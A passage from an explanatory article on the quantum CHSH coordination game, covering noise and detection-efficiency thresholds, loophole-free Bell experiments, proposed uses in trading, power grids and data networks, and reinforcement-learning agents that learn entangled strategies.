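With ten per cent noise (v = 0.9), each correlation falls from 0.707 to 0.636 in size, S falls to 2.55 and the winning probability falls to 0.818. The players can expect to win 818 of 1,000 rounds, compared with 854 with perfect pairs and 750 without any particles, so the noise removes about a third of their advantage.

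Players can estimate v beforehand by measuring both particles of some spare pairs along the same direction. The two results always match for perfect pairs and differ with probability (1 − v)/2 for noisy ones. This error rate is 5 per cent for v = 0.9, and the advantage disappears when it reaches 14.6 per cent. *On the viability of Transatlantic Quantum Entanglement Distribution* (2026), a study of sending entangled photons across the Atlantic by satellite and high-altitude relay, gives the same limit. It estimates that about 300 detected pairs would be enough to demonstrate a violation of the CHSH inequality at a 5 per cent error rate.

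Errors from different sources multiply. Let e be the amount by which a pair's overlap with the ideal state falls short of 1, and let m be the chance that a player's equipment reports the wrong result. For a common kind of noise, Li, Kikura and colleagues (2026), in *Operational criteria for quantum advantage in latency-constrained nonlocal games*, use

v = (1 − 4e/3) × (1 − 2m)².

With e = 0.04 and m = 0.002, v is 0.939 and the players win 83.2 per cent of rounds.

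These thresholds apply to players with a common payoff. Players with conflicting interests may stop following the advice at much lower noise levels, as the airlines would at about 2 per cent.

### A missing particle still needs an answer

Photons get lost in fibres, and detectors miss some of those that arrive. Experimenters often discard the affected rounds and calculate S from the rest. Players can't discard rounds, because a trader who fails to act by the deadline has still made a choice.

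Discarding rounds would also let players without entanglement cheat. Suppose a source guesses Alice's type at random and tells both players its guess, g. Bob plays g AND y. Alice plays 0 if the guess was right, and otherwise claims that her particle was lost. They win every round that counts while discarding only half the rounds. If Alice had to play 0 in the other half too, they would win half of those rounds, and their overall win rate would fall back to 75 per cent.

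So what should an honest player do when the detector stays silent? The best simple rule is to play 0. Let η be the *detection efficiency*, the probability that a player's particle arrives and registers. If both particles register, the players win with the quantum probability. If only one does, that player's result is a fair coin toss and they win half the time. If neither does, both play 0 and win 75 per cent of the time. Therefore

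S = 2√2 × v × η² + 2(1 − η)²,

which exceeds 2 only if η is greater than 2/(1 + √2 × v). For perfect pairs the threshold is 0.828. For v = 0.9 it rises to 0.88.

| Detection efficiency | Winning probability, v = 1 | Winning probability, v = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| 95% | 0.820 | 0.788 |
| 90% | 0.789 | 0.760 |
| 85% | 0.761 | 0.736 |
| 80% | 0.736 | 0.714 |
| 50% | 0.651 | 0.642 |

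Below the threshold, players would do better to ignore the particles and always play 0. Tossing a coin for each missing result would be worse still, since even perfect pairs would then need an efficiency of 84.1 per cent.

Loss in the fibre limits how far players can send photons. Li and colleagues assume a loss of a quarter of a decibel per kilometre. At that rate, even with perfect detectors and a source halfway between the players, efficiency falls below 82.8 per cent once each photon travels more than about 3.3 kilometres.

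Players can avoid the limit if they know in advance whether they share a pair. They can store the pair in atoms or electrons, and both can receive a signal that it is ready before their types arrive. If no pair is ready, they both play 0. If a perfect pair is ready in a share h of rounds, they win with probability 0.75 + 0.104h, so an unreliable supply never makes them worse off. Measuring a stored particle always gives a result, though sometimes the wrong one.

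### Bell tests without loopholes

Physicists have faced the same losses in Bell tests. A test has a *detection loophole* if ready-made answers that also determine which particles go missing could explain its results. It has a *locality loophole* if a signal about one device's measurement could have reached the other device in time to affect its result. Before 2015, experiments had closed each loophole separately, but none had closed both.

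Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, closed both loopholes in Delft. They used one electron in each of two diamond chips 1,280 metres apart. Each electron emitted a photon entangled with it, and the two photons met at a station between the laboratories. A particular pattern of detections there left the two electrons entangled. About six attempts in a billion succeeded. The failures did not open a loophole, because the station identified the entangled pairs before any information about the measurement choices could reach it.

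Light takes 4.27 microseconds to travel between the two laboratories. Within that time, each laboratory had to draw a random bit, rotate its electron's spin accordingly and finish reading the spin. The reading took 3.7 microseconds and was correct about 97 per cent of the time in one laboratory and 96 per cent in the other. In 220 hours the team completed 245 trials and found S = 2.42 ± 0.20, which corresponds to a winning rate of about 80 per cent. Local devices, even ones that remembered all earlier rounds, would produce a violation at least that large with probability 0.039.

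That is fairly weak evidence by the standards of physics, but two other groups soon added to it. They violated a related inequality with photons less than three months after the first Delft run, according to *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016), which describes a second run in Delft. The two groups' measuring stations were 58 metres apart in Vienna and 184.9 metres apart in Boulder, Colorado, according to Gill and colleagues.

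*Loophole-free Bell inequality violation with superconducting circuits* (Storz, Schär and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in Zurich that linked two circuits 30 metres apart through a supercooled tube. The team ran more than a million trials and measured S = 2.075.

The highest recent score, S = 2.583 ± 0.002, comes from an experiment that closed fewer loopholes. In *Postselection-loophole-free Bell test under strict spacetime constraints*, Vijayadharan, Bolaños and colleagues (2026) sent photons to two stations 49 metres apart. They closed the locality loophole, made the measurement choices independent of the source, and used fast switches to avoid discarding photons that arrived at the wrong time. They left the detection loophole open because their equipment cannot reach 82.8 per cent efficiency.

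| Experiment | Distance | S | Winning rate | Rounds counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hensen and colleagues, electrons | 1,280 m | 2.42 | 80% | all 245 with a pair ready |
| Storz and colleagues, circuits | 30 m | 2.075 | 75.9% | all, more than a million |
| Vijayadharan and colleagues, photons | 49 m | 2.583 | 82.3% | only those with both photons detected |

The last row has the highest winning rate, but players who had to answer every round with that equipment would win less than 75 per cent of the time. The 83 per cent that Pappa and colleagues measured also comes from detected pairs, as does the longer-range result in *Violation of Bell Inequality with Time-Energy Entangled Photons* (2026). That paper reports a violation by 4.3 standard deviations across 10.2 kilometres of open air. The average visibility was 78 per cent, enough for a winning rate of about 77.6 per cent if no photons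 were lost.

### What a player needs and a physicist does not

A physicist running a Bell test wants to exclude every local explanation, so the measurement choices must be random and the stations must be too far apart for any signal, even of an unknown kind, to connect them in time. A player who only wants a higher payoff can ignore most of these requirements. Secret communication between the devices would invalidate the experiment, but it would not make the player win less often.

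An experiment good enough to test a theory may be of little use to a player. The Zurich experiment gave overwhelming evidence against local hidden variables because the team ran so many trials, but the same setup would raise a player's winning rate by less than one percentage point. The Delft experiment produced about one usable pair per hour, which was enough for its test, but a trader with the same equipment would almost never have a pair ready when making a decision.

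Players also have to pay for the particles. If a win is worth 1 and a loss nothing, a pair with v = 0.9 raises the expected payoff by 0.068 over the best classical strategy, so players would do better without the pairs if each cost more than that. A physicist who only needs to demonstrate a violation once doesn't have to recover the cost from winnings.

### When the players can simply talk

If Alice can send Bob one bit before their decisions are due, she can tell him her type and they can win every round without entangled particles. Entanglement is useful only if the deadline leaves enough time to measure a particle but too little for a message to arrive.

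Some high quantum scores have no bearing on coordination at a distance. Google Research's *A game you cannot win unless you have a quantum computer*, published in November 2026, reports a 98.3 per cent winning rate in the magic-square game, where the classical limit is 88.9 per cent. The researchers ran both players on one superconducting processor, where the players could communicate by wire, so the score measures how well the processor works.

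Li and colleagues set out in April 2026 what players who are truly short of time would need. They build on a 2024 proposal by Ding and Jiang to use entanglement in high-frequency trading, and they state three criteria:

- **Fidelity.** The pairs and measurements must be good enough for the quantum strategy to beat the best classical one. For the CHSH game, combined errors must reduce the correlations by less than 29.3 per cent, which is the condition v > 0.707 again.
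- **Rate.** The players must get enough pairs to show a statistically significant advantage before the payoffs or the probabilities of the types change.
- **Decision time.** Choosing a measurement and making it must take less time than the deadline allows.

The rate criterion requires enough rounds that classical players would match the quantum players' expected number of wins less than, say, 5 per cent of the time. With v = 0.939 this takes about 75 rounds. Those rounds are needed to prove the advantage, but quantum players have a higher expected payoff from the first round. Meeting the criterion also does not guarantee a visible lead, since quantum players will fall short of their own expected score in about half of all runs.

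To meet the criteria, Li and colleagues propose two stations joined by 50 kilometres of fibre, each with 250 ytterbium atoms in optical cavities. Each atom emits a photon, and photons from the two stations meet halfway, as in Delft. An attempt succeeds about 0.8 per cent of the time. The result takes about 240 microseconds to come back, so the stations use many atoms in turn instead of waiting for one. They calculate an output of 7,900 entangled pairs per second. A player can turn and measure an atom in 1 microsecond.

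This would supply 79 pairs in 10 milliseconds, just enough for the advantage to be significant at the expected noise level. If the payoffs stay the same for 100 milliseconds, errors could reduce the correlations by about 20 per cent and the advantage would still be significant.

Nobody has built this system. The figures combine numerical simulations with component performance that other groups have reported or that the researchers expect soon. The projected rate is more than twenty million times the Delft rate, over a much longer distance. All five authors also work at Nanofiber Quantum Technologies, a company with an interest in this kind of hardware.

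### Trading, power grids and data networks

Li and colleagues name three uses. In trading, a firm places a buy order and a sell order at each of two exchanges, and its server at each exchange decides which to submit first. Each server watches for a sign that the usual relation between the two markets has changed. If both see it, one should submit its buy order first and the other its sell order. Otherwise, both should submit the same type first. Two controllers on a power grid face a similar problem when they detect possible faults and choose between emergency modes, as do two devices that direct network traffic when they detect congestion.

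The first three columns of times below are theirs. The last column shows how far a message could travel through ordinary fibre before the decision is due.

| Use | Time to decide | Time for a message | How long the payoffs hold | Reach of a fibre message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | 1–10 µs | over 100 µs | 1–10 s | 0.2–2 km |
| Power grids | 1–10 ms | 100 ms–1 s | over 1 min | 210–2,100 km |
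| Data networks | 1–10 µs | 10 µs–10 ms | 10 ms–10 s | 0.2–2 km |

Trading has the strongest case. The two New York exchanges in the example, Nasdaq and the NYSE, are 56.3 kilometres apart, and light needs 188 microseconds to travel between them, so no link could cut the delay to under 10 microseconds. Making both decisions in one place does not help either, because the news appears at both exchanges. A server halfway between them would wait 94 microseconds for the news, and its orders would take another 94 to reach the exchanges.

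The firm could instead wait for a message and win every round. Without waiting, it would win 83.2 per cent of rounds with the projected hardware, so waiting is better if the delay reduces the prize by less than about 17 per cent. If the opportunity lasts only a few microseconds, the firm would probably lose the whole prize by waiting.

The power-grid case is much weaker. The long message times include processing, security checks and other network delays. A dedicated fibre could carry a single bit over 50 kilometres in 0.24 milliseconds, well before a deadline of 1 to 10 milliseconds. The controllers would need a fibre to share entanglement anyway, so they would do better to send the bit through it. Or both alarms could go to one controller. Entanglement would make sense only if some rule required even a one-bit message to go through the slow checks.

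Data networks fall in between. Two devices in the same building could use a direct cable or let one machine make both decisions, although that machine might become a bottleneck. Devices in different cities cannot exchange messages within 10 microseconds by any means. The three criteria do not include the price of the quantum equipment or these alternatives, so meeting all three does not show that entanglement is the cheapest solution.

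The quantum advantage also depends on the payoffs. Li and colleagues call the trading example a toy model. When only one server sees the sign, the payoff is 1 − β for matching and β for differing. This is the CHSH game at β = 0, but the quantum advantage is gone at β = 1/2, because matching and differing then have the same payoff in these cases, and the servers can get the best payoff in the other two cases without entanglement.

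The quantum advantage can also disappear when alarms are rare. According to Lawson and colleagues' formula for biased types, the CHSH game with equal prizes has no quantum advantage if the two alarms are independent and each sounds less than about 29 per cent of the time. Fault alarms on a well-run grid should be far rarer than that. They may well be correlated, or a double fault may be especially damaging, and either could restore an advantage. But its size can't be inferred from the standard game, in which both types are 1 a quarter of the time.

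### Agents that learn the strategy by playing

In all the examples so far, someone who knew quantum theory worked out the measurements. In 2026, two groups tested whether software agents could find the measurements through *reinforcement learning*, in which agents adjust their behaviour by trial and error to earn more reward.

Gardiner, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate via Quantum Entanglement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treated the CHSH game as a black box. Their agents received types, chose actions and learned whether they had won. The software could adjust both the shared state and each agent's measurements. A mathematical step called QuantumSoftmax ensured that it tried only measurements allowed by quantum theory.

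Gardiner and colleagues ran the training from 30 random starting points, first as described and then with a small extra reward for unpredictable actions. Without the extra reward, three of the 30 runs got stuck at the classical rate of 75 per cent. With it, all 30 beat that rate, and the worst achieved 99.9 per cent of the largest possible advantage, winning about 85.3 per cent of rounds. They suggest that runs get stuck because a fixed plan, such as always playing 0, is the best the agents can do without entanglement, and small changes to it don't improve their winning rate.

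They also trained agents on a routing problem closer to the network example. Two routers each send customers to one of two servers without knowing how long the other router's customer will take. A server with no customers works on a background task and becomes more efficient at it the longer it goes without interruption. For most levels of background output, customers waited less time with the agents that used entanglement than with the best known strategy without it.

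Dahia and Szabo (2026), in *Quantum Advantage in Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave each quantum agent one qubit and let the agent learn only how to rotate the qubit before measuring it. They trained each version from 10 starting points for 20,000 steps and tested it on 1,000 rounds. Agents with entangled qubits won close to 85.4 per cent of rounds, while agents with ordinary software or unentangled qubits won about 75 per cent or below. Comparing entangled with unentangled qubits separates the effect of entanglement from that of using a quantum circuit.

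But their explanation of the result is partly wrong. They write that the advantage lies entirely in the rounds where both types are 1, which they say no classical strategy can win. No classical strategy can win in all four combinations of types, but a classical pair can win whenever both types are 1. If Alice always plays 0 and Bob copies his type, they win all of those rounds and lose only when Bob's type is 1 and Alice's is 0.

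Dahia and Szabo also object that Gardiner and colleagues' agents depend on a shared coordinator during play. Real agents would not need the coordinator, which is a software convenience, because Gardiner and colleagues proved that separate measurements on shared particles can reproduce everything it does.

Both groups simulated the entanglement on ordinary computers, and Dahia and Szabo's simulation had no noise. A program that calculates the joint probabilities for both agents has access to both types, so these experiments show that agents can learn the strategy but not that they can carry it out at a distance.

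Learning with real particles would also use up many of them. Each training run by Gardiner and colleagues lasted 2.56 million rounds. That would take more than five minutes at the projected 7,900 pairs per second, but the payoffs in the trading example hold for at most 10 seconds. Gardiner and colleagues suggest that agents could train on a simulation of the particles they will have, including their flaws, and use real ones only when they play.
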